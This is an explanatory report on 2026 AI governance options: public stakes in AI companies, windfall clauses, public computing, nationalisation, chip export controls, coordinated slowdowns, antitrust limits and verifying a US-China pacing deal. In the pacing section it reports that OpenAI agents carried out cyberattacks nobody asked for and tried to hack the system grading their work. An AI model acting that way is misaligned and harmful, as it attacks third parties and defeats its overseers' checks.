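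In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make large AI companies hand over half their stock in a one-time tax. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company with other businesses would first have to separate them from its AI business, so that the public received shares only in the AI business.

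A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that could cause widespread job losses or other harm, so his bill would give the government much more control over companies than the Intel deal does. Even so, with half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone, and a company's directors normally decide when to release a product.

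*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, promises payments of more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people, so the arithmetic is right. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters the money would come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend on the other half of the stock, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, about as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026. Many AI companies still lose money, as Sanders acknowledged, so payments on this scale are unlikely soon.

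OpenAI has discussed a much smaller proposal of its own, which would give the government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants every leading American developer to put the same percentage into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. SiliconANGLE (2026) calculated that 5% of Anthropic would be worth $48.25 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of the two stakes each year, every American would get about $13 a year. Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration in June, according to Quartz (2026).

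Trump likes the idea of a public stake, but his advisers have disagreed about its form. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred to put shares into Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children, while the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted a type of sovereign wealth fund. Individual accounts would give families money but spread any votes among millions of holders, whereas a fund could vote as one large shareholder.

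| Arrangement | Claim on profits | Formal say over conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Intel grant, 2024 | Part of the cash a project earns above a set amount | Several conditions, with repayment possible after a breach |
| Intel shares, 2025 | About 10% | Almost none |
| U.S. Steel golden share, 2025 | None | Veto over listed decisions |
| OpenAI's proposal, 2026 | 5% | Not settled |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | 50% | Half the votes |

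Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad. The bill has rules against moving offshore to escape the tax, but investors would be harder to keep. Those who bought shares last year have already provided their money, so a one-time tax can't make them withdraw it. New investors would have to believe that the government wouldn't repeat the tax. If they saw a 20% chance of another 50% tax, they would value the shares about 10% lower, and the companies would raise less money from each sale of stock. A voluntary 5% stake would cost investors much less.

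### When the owner is also the regulator

In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, Tom's Hardware reports. The talks about a 5% stake became public six days later. If the government had owned that stake, and a longer delay had cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would have lost about $4.3 billion on paper. With the 50% stake Sanders wants, it would have lost $43 billion. An official deciding whether a model was safe enough to release would know that a delay could cost the government money.

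Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* that a government that owns shares comes to care more about its return than about the public interest. Intel's experience gives his warning some support. According to Patterson and Mallaby, Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies after the deal and asked them to consider Intel's chips. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI hopes for similar help, because investors would be more willing to buy shares in a company the government backs. Government backing would also make it harder for the government to let OpenAI fail.

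Governments already have a financial interest in company profits. The US federal government taxes them at 21%, so a 5% stake in OpenAI would raise its total claim on the company's profits to about 25%. A financial interest doesn't always decide policy. The Werd I/O blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* points out that Britain earns tax from fossil fuels and still promoted electric cars, and that governments both tax cigarettes and restrict them. But OpenAI pays little or no profit tax while it makes losses, whereas the government's shares would be worth billions immediately, and their price would react to regulators' announcements.

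Keeping the shares in an independent fund, with no contact between its managers and safety officials, would reduce the conflict. Altman's suggestion that every developer contribute equally would also help, because the government would have no financial reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. It would still have a reason to protect all of them from costly rules.

Public ownership could create problems abroad too. Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder might expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions. An AI developer in the same position might have to convince foreign government customers that the US government couldn't read their data.

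### Taxes and windfall clauses

A government doesn't need to own stock in AI companies if its only aim is for the public to share the gains. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) lists some alternatives, including a share of AI companies' pre-tax income and a tax on every token their models process. Anthropic has said it is exploring a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans from taxes on the AI industry.

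A token tax would raise money even from companies that report no profit, but it would fall hardest on cheap models and the small firms and schools that rely on them. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million tokens, and double the price of one that costs $1.

A windfall clause is a promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed one for AI companies in 2020, with rates that rise as profits grow relative to the world economy. Under a hypothetical schedule, a company pays nothing on its first $50 billion of annual profit, 10% on profit between $50 billion and $200 billion, 25% between $200 billion and $1 trillion, and 50% above that.

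| Annual profit | Calculation | Payment | Share of profit | Payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | Below the first threshold | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| $100 billion | 10% of $50 billion | $5 billion | 5% | $15 |
| $500 billion | $15 billion + 25% of $300 billion | $90 billion | 18% | $265 |
| $2 trillion | $15 billion + $200 billion + 50% of $1 trillion | $715 billion | 36% | $2,100 |

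Such a clause takes no cash from a company that is losing money or earning ordinary profits. But it does lower the expected return for investors, many of whom buy shares in the hope of an enormous success. Suppose they see a 10% chance that a company will earn $500 billion a year and otherwise expect it to earn $40 billion. The expected annual profit is $86 billion and the expected payment under the clause is $9 billion, or about a tenth of that profit.

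A voluntary promise is also easiest to change when it starts to look expensive. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. It abolished the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares instead. Companies can also keep reported profits low by spending more on chips. That weakens a tax as well as a voluntary promise, though a company can't cancel a tax. Neither a promise nor a tax gives the public any say over how a developer trains or releases its models.

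### What public computing can buy

Governments can also buy or build computing capacity for people who can't afford it. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The federal task force that designed it asked for $2.6 billion over six years, much more than the pilot has received. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but left funding for its construction to later budgets.

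The European Union has larger plans. In July 2026 it invited bids to build seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) puts the public money on offer at €10 billion. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, this includes contributions from member states, and the EU hopes private investors will add another €20 billion. But Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion of the total is firm so far, and that the chips will still be American.

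The table compares each sum with the $38 billion up-front cost of one gigawatt.

| Programme | Money | Share of one gigawatt | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $15 million a year | 0.04% | Independent tests of some models |
| CalCompute | No construction money in SB 53 | 0% | A plan |
| EU gigafactories, firm money | About $1.1 billion | 3% | Research access |
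| NAIRR, as its designers proposed | $2.6 billion over six years | 7% | Research access across the country |
| EU gigafactories, public money | $11.4 billion | 30% | Large training runs |
| EU gigafactories, with the hoped-for private money | $34.2 billion | 90% | Models that follow the frontier |

**Independent testing** needs the least money. The tests that Scott Alexander priced at $25 million a year would cost less than a thousandth as much as a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. A public tester mostly needs skilled staff and access to the companies' models, which a large data centre doesn't provide.

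**Research access** costs more but can reach many people. If NAIRR received $433 million a year and spent it all on renting H100 chips at $2 an hour each, it could keep about 25,000 of them running all year. That would give 5,000 research projects five chips each, enough for many studies of how models work and why they fail. By comparison, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

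**A rival frontier system** would be harder to build with public money. If the EU raises all €30 billion, its seven gigafactories will together have about 0.9 gigawatts of capacity at American prices, less than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The EU originally described each gigafactory as holding about 100,000 advanced chips, so one might still be able to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's. But a rival would also have to pay for experiments. Matching OpenAI's development compute would cost about $25 billion a year, roughly NASA's entire budget.

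A public laboratory can be useful without building the most capable models. In September 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open model trained on a national supercomputer. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size would cost about $9 million. Apertus is far behind the frontier, but its developers published the training data and methods as well as the parameters, so outsiders can study why it behaves as it does.

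Some researchers and politicians want several countries to share the cost of a larger AI laboratory, and often compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN's annual budget is about $1.5 billion, or 4% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. To match the computing power OpenAI uses for development, ten countries would each have to pay about $2.5 billion a year. They would also have to agree on where to put the laboratory and who could use its models.

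Owning computers doesn't guarantee control over them. Tran notes that a publicly owned facility may still depend on a supplier's software, updates and prices. To change supplier, a government may have to rewrite its applications, move its data and retrain its staff. The EU could reduce this risk by requiring the gigafactories to use software that runs on chips from several manufacturers. The EU also needs a public process for allocating computing time, or a few well-connected companies could get most of it.

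### Full nationalisation

Government takeover of the developers is the most complete form of public influence. Few politicians propose this outright, but Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, told other executives to take the possibility seriously. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading laboratories.

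The democratic argument for nationalisation is that if a few executives can choose how quickly to automate people's jobs, or whether to build a system that nobody is sure how to control, voters ought to be able to overrule them. Sanders says the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no". Nationalisation would also end the commercial race inside the country. A single public laboratory could spend three more months on testing without losing customers to a rival, and its researchers could share safety work that companies now keep secret.

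David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues against nationalisation. He wrote that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that America would not have won the race if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system. Unlike a company, a government can arrest people, and it could use a powerful model to watch its critics. Private developers can at least refuse some requests, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Civil servants in a national laboratory would find it harder to refuse, and the government could keep their work secret.

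Nationalisation would also be expensive. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. At the valuations behind the 5% figures, OpenAI and Anthropic would together cost about $1.8 trillion, or around 6% of annual US output. The government would get models, code and contracts but few data centres, because both companies rent nearly all their computing, and the researchers would be free to leave. Private investors would probably stop funding American frontier AI, so taxpayers would also have to cover the two companies' computing bills, which currently total about $90 billion a year.

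The United States has nationalised industries quickly in past emergencies. During the Second World War, it built its own shipyards, aircraft factories and synthetic rubber plants. In the financial crisis of 2008–09, it took about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors. The government sold its last General Motors shares in 2013, at a loss of roughly $10 billion. It withdrew after both emergencies, but a national AI laboratory would have no obvious date for withdrawal.

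Nuclear power is a closer precedent. In 1946, Congress gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, a monopoly over nuclear materials and technology. This kept a dangerous technology out of private hands for eight years and put elected politicians, rather than generals, in charge. But the commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and critics accused it of neglecting safety. In 1974, Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate agency.

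## Export controls, coordinated slowdowns and agreements between states

Governments and companies can also try to slow the race itself, which inspections and public computing do not do. American export controls protect a lead that could give the country time to work on safety, but today's lead would provide only a few weeks or months. A joint slowdown by American companies would achieve more than Anthropic delaying alone, though antitrust law may stand in the way. The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but the agreement does not limit what either can build.

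### Chip controls as a way to buy time

Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or models to other countries. Amodei argued for them in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough. He said that if the United States and China were level, each would have good economic and military reasons to push ahead. He also called the standard argument against American safety laws, that China would overtake a country that slowed down, "absolutely correct".

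A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Holding the rival back leaves more time to be careful than speeding up does. Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe and still be in front. He admitted the plan might be futile.

The lead is now much shorter than two years. Using a quarter of it for safety work, as in Amodei's example, would give 23 days on Raschka's estimate of the gap between open and closed models, and about 68 days on Wang's higher estimate of nine months. Amodei's plan would allow long safety work only if export controls widened the gap in capability, which has not clearly widened so far.

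### What Washington lets Nvidia sell

US controls on chip exports to China have changed often. The first broad controls, in October 2022, limited chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections, but developers found ways to train models on it. The US restricted the H800 as well in 2023. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which is poor for training but good for running finished models. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, then let Nvidia sell it again in return for 15% of the revenue.

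On December 2, 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), argued to senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor under American control that could let China catch up. China has plenty of electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Chhabra urged the government to refuse sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20.

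Six days later, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. Under a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2026, officials would judge applications for chips of about that level case by case, instead of presuming that they should refuse. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers. The stronger Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

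Half of American sales could be a large number of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies together owned the equivalent of roughly 0.7 to 1 million H100s at the end of 2025. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory, so a million H200s would roughly double that stock. If American compute stayed the same, America's lead, measured as a ratio, would halve, which equals a loss of about nine months of growth in compute.

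Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei backs three bills to tighten export controls in his November essay. The MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chip-making equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales, much as it can with weapons. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, reports that Congress is also questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls and other matters.

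### Smuggling, Huawei and a more hostile rival

Smugglers can get around export controls on a small scale. Citing SemiAnalysis estimates, Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, including around 10,000 H100s. The H100s must have reached it through smugglers or a shell company outside China. He said the controls were never meant to stop purchases of that size. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a purchase that large is much harder to hide. Ten thousand H100s is also only about 1% of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

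Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. In 2025, this worried Amodei less than chip purchases, because the owner can cut off a tenant at once, whereas a company that buys chips can keep using them to train new models. But in his September 2026 essay he asked Washington to crack down on remote access as well as smuggling, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

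Nvidia makes the stronger objection that every chip it can't sell in China is a sale for Huawei, and that the income helps Huawei to improve. Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that their makers produced perhaps a hundred times as many. China also can't legally buy ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips.

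The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. If the most dangerous systems arrive by 2030, the controls are worthwhile even if they make Huawei stronger by 2038. If those systems arrive in 2040, the controls will have given China a reason to build its own industry and left the United States with less influence over it. Both companies also have money at stake. Nvidia wants customers, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys the same scarce chips they want.

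Controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's help in slowing AI while trying to widen the American lead. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a story from the state-run Global Times carried by People's Daily, attributed his proposals to fear of competition. Chinese officials would probably oppose the controls whatever reasons Americans gave, so these statements can't show how much harm the essay did, but Xiang's objection would occur to any Chinese negotiator.

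### From a staff letter to a speed limit

American developers can slow down without waiting for China. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On July 28, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which stated that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace" AI development and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, according to The AI Daily Brief. The letter sought the ability to slow down later and did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

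*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for slower progress now. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement). The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though this is an untested guess.

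His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

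Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He believes they would have plenty to study now, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Karpf notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It combines risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators with a speed limit on self-improvement and powers to hold back dangerous models. Under the speed limit, a company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could extend the wait. The company could still study the new model, and the rule itself would not stop it from selling access.

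Anthropic will start by waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Amodei says this period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might have reacted differently to a longer delay.

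### Why a six-week delay saves two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put these measures into its model of AI progress. The table gives its median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | What it postpones | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
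| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

All of these figures are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low, and the last two rest on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

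The pretraining delay achieves so little because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep running experiments and finding better methods during the six weeks. The run that starts in January will benefit from that work and should produce a better model than a November run would, so Anthropic recovers much of the lost time. A waiting period is harder to make up for because it keeps the newest model out of the research, and each generation adds another wait.

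The mathematician Olle Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches the level he fears most. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add only 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits approach the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

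Competitors reduce the effect further. Suppose one company would build a dangerous system in 12 months and its closest rival would build one in 12.5 months. If only the first company loses six weeks, a dangerous system arrives just two weeks later, because the rival builds one first. If both lose six weeks, it arrives six weeks later.

Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies spend on AI research, which would slow the experiments directly. He also thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far more than the American lead allows. His group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused a deal, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of their disagreement is about how long the safety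 work will take, and neither can point to a reliable estimate.

### The antitrust problem

An agreement between competitors to slow down closely resembles a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the legal risk under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. An agreement between developers to stop building and releasing models would limit output.

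The risk depends on the form of the agreement. Felstead considers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposed scheme, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others pause work on similar models.

- If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to attack, but nothing holds the others to it.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the companies have a better defence. Still, one company's failed test stops another company's work.
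- If the companies sign a pact with each other, the legal risk is greatest.

AI companies that agree with each other to slow development may violate antitrust law even if they have a good safety reason. In 1978, an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Judges might be more sympathetic about a risk of catastrophe, but a company would have to spend years in court to find out. A company that lost could owe its customers three times their losses. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials had promised not to.

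The government could reduce the antitrust risk of safety agreements between AI companies. The Justice Department and the FTC, which have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could publish guidance on which agreements they would accept. Congress could create a safe harbour modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks, as an earlier article in Lawfare suggests. A narrower proposal, in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, would help American companies work together against rivals that copy their models.

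In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks. There is good reason to be suspicious, because companies allowed to discuss when to release models can easily move on to discussing prices, and all of them would save money by racing less. For this reason, Felstead wants any exemption to be narrow.

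The simplest way to coordinate a slowdown is a law that makes every developer wait. Companies that obey it aren't conspiring and don't have to discuss their plans with each other. A law is also better for public accountability than an antitrust exemption, which would let five companies decide how fast to go. Under a law, a public body would decide and could fine a company that ignored it. Amodei said in 2025 that one law can bind all the Western companies but no law binds both the United States and China.

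### A hotline with China

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises.

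A hotline would be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power network by mistake. Chinese officials might assume the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could stop them from retaliating. But the channel places no limit on training or releasing models. The leaders also disagree about the danger. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

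Small agreements have sometimes come before larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had already been negotiating about tests for years, and each could detect many of the other's explosions from far away, while AI research is much harder to detect.

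### What an agreement would have to check

Anthropic has described a credible pause as one in which several leading developers, in more than one country, stop under the same conditions and can verify that the others have stopped. Felstead notes that the parties would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. A slowdown is harder to verify than a full stop because the parties would keep their data centres running.

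| Promise | What outsiders could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No more than an agreed amount of compute | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales | Spread undeclared chips over ordinary data centres |
| No training run above an agreed size | Records from the chips, visits by inspectors | Split the run between sites or hide it among other work |
| No release before testing | The release itself, and tests by outsiders | Use the model secretly inside the government |
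| No use of a new model in research for 90 days | Company logs, inspectors, interviews with staff | Describe the research as testing or customer service |

Large buildings are the easiest to see, but estimates about even these can be very uncertain. Epoch AI's highest estimate for the Horinger site was about four times its lowest. A device that confirms a chip's location, as the Chip Security Act would require, could therefore help verify an agreement as well as catch smugglers.

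A smaller hidden site could still train large models. Suppose a country conceals 20,000 H100s in a data centre that uses about 28 megawatts, which is not unusual for a commercial site. At the speeds assumed earlier, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about five months. They could repeat a run the size of DeepSeek V3's in five days. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of detecting the five-month run but almost no chance of detecting the five-day one.

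The 90-day wait would be the hardest promise to check from outside. A model writing code for a customer runs on the same chips, and uses about as much electricity, as one designing its successor, so somebody has to read the logs. Embedded evaluators could do this inside an American company, but China would hardly accept American inspectors in DeepSeek's offices, nor would the United States accept Chinese inspectors in its own companies, because anyone who sees enough to verify the research could also copy it.

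Cheating is worthwhile if the likely gain is larger than the likely punishment:

(1 − p) × gain if nobody notices > p × loss if caught

If a state would lose three times as much from being caught breaking an agreement as it would gain from cheating undetected, a 25% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the loss and gain are equal, the chance has to be 50%. If inspections have a 10% chance of finding a secret project each month, the chance of discovery is 27% after three months and 47% after six, so a short project is much more tempting than a long one.

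The threatened loss also has to be believable. A country that catches its rival cheating can start racing again, but that exposes both of them to the danger they wanted to avoid. A punishment that mainly hurts the cheat, such as cutting off something valuable, would be better.

### Who gains from a slower pace

Elliot Leavy argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) that Amodei's plan would give China the market for open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw such a model once it is published, so a rule requiring that every model can be withdrawn would keep American companies from publishing theirs. Leavy reports that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, and he expects China to gain influence over the developing countries that build on them.

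Download counts overstate use, because software often fetches the same model repeatedly, but export controls don't address this objection. The details of a rule matter more. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December, so a rule covering only the strongest models would not apply to it. A 90-day wait before using a model for research also doesn't stop a company from publishing it. But a testing requirement for all capable open models would cause the harm Leavy describes.

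According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to the more general fear that slowing down helps China by saying that the United States has other ways of holding China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for one wait of 60 to 90 days, but not for a long series of waits unless China waited too.

Other critics think Anthropic would benefit most. Karpf points out that the company was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares safety rules to approval tests designed by a drug company to keep cheaper copies of its medicines off the market.

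The effect of making companies wait when they have a "much stronger" model depends on what that model is compared with. If a company has to wait only when its model is better than every other model, only the leader waits, and followers have time to catch up. Anthropic's 14-day promise works this way, since it covers models that advance the frontier. If a company has to wait whenever its model is much better than its own previous one, followers have to wait as well, and the leader keeps its place. Legislators could choose the first version, though it would do less to slow the industry as a whole.

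### Restricting China while bargaining with it

Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China and keep its export controls. There is some precedent for doing both. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, and this did not prevent treaties on nuclear weapons. More recently, at the September 2026 summit, Xi agreed to the hotline while American controls were still in force, less than two weeks after his commerce ministry had attacked Amodei's essay.

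China would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline, but a pacing agreement would require it to stay in second place in a technology that both governments think will decide their military power, while the United States kept restricting its access to chips. China would want something in return, and the obvious thing to offer is more access to chips. The United States can't use the controls to persuade China to accept inspectors if it will keep them whatever China does.

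Selling chips as a reward is risky because China would keep them if it later broke the agreement. Renting would be safer. Chinese developers could use American chips in data centres outside China while they kept to the agreed pace. The owner could disconnect them if they exceeded it, and could see how much compute each tenant used, which would make part of the agreement easier to verify. But China would have to trust the United States not to disconnect its developers for some other reason, and the US government would have to allow the remote access that Amodei now wants it to stop.

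Before making any agreement, both governments would have to believe that the danger was real. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that treaties might make AI perhaps 10% safer, and that two rival powers would agree to more only if they saw compelling evidence of a threat to both. He advised people who wanted a pause to look for that evidence first. By September 2026 he thought the attacks by OpenAI's agents were serious enough to justify slowing down, but Trump responded to his essay by saying that whoever wins AI wins.
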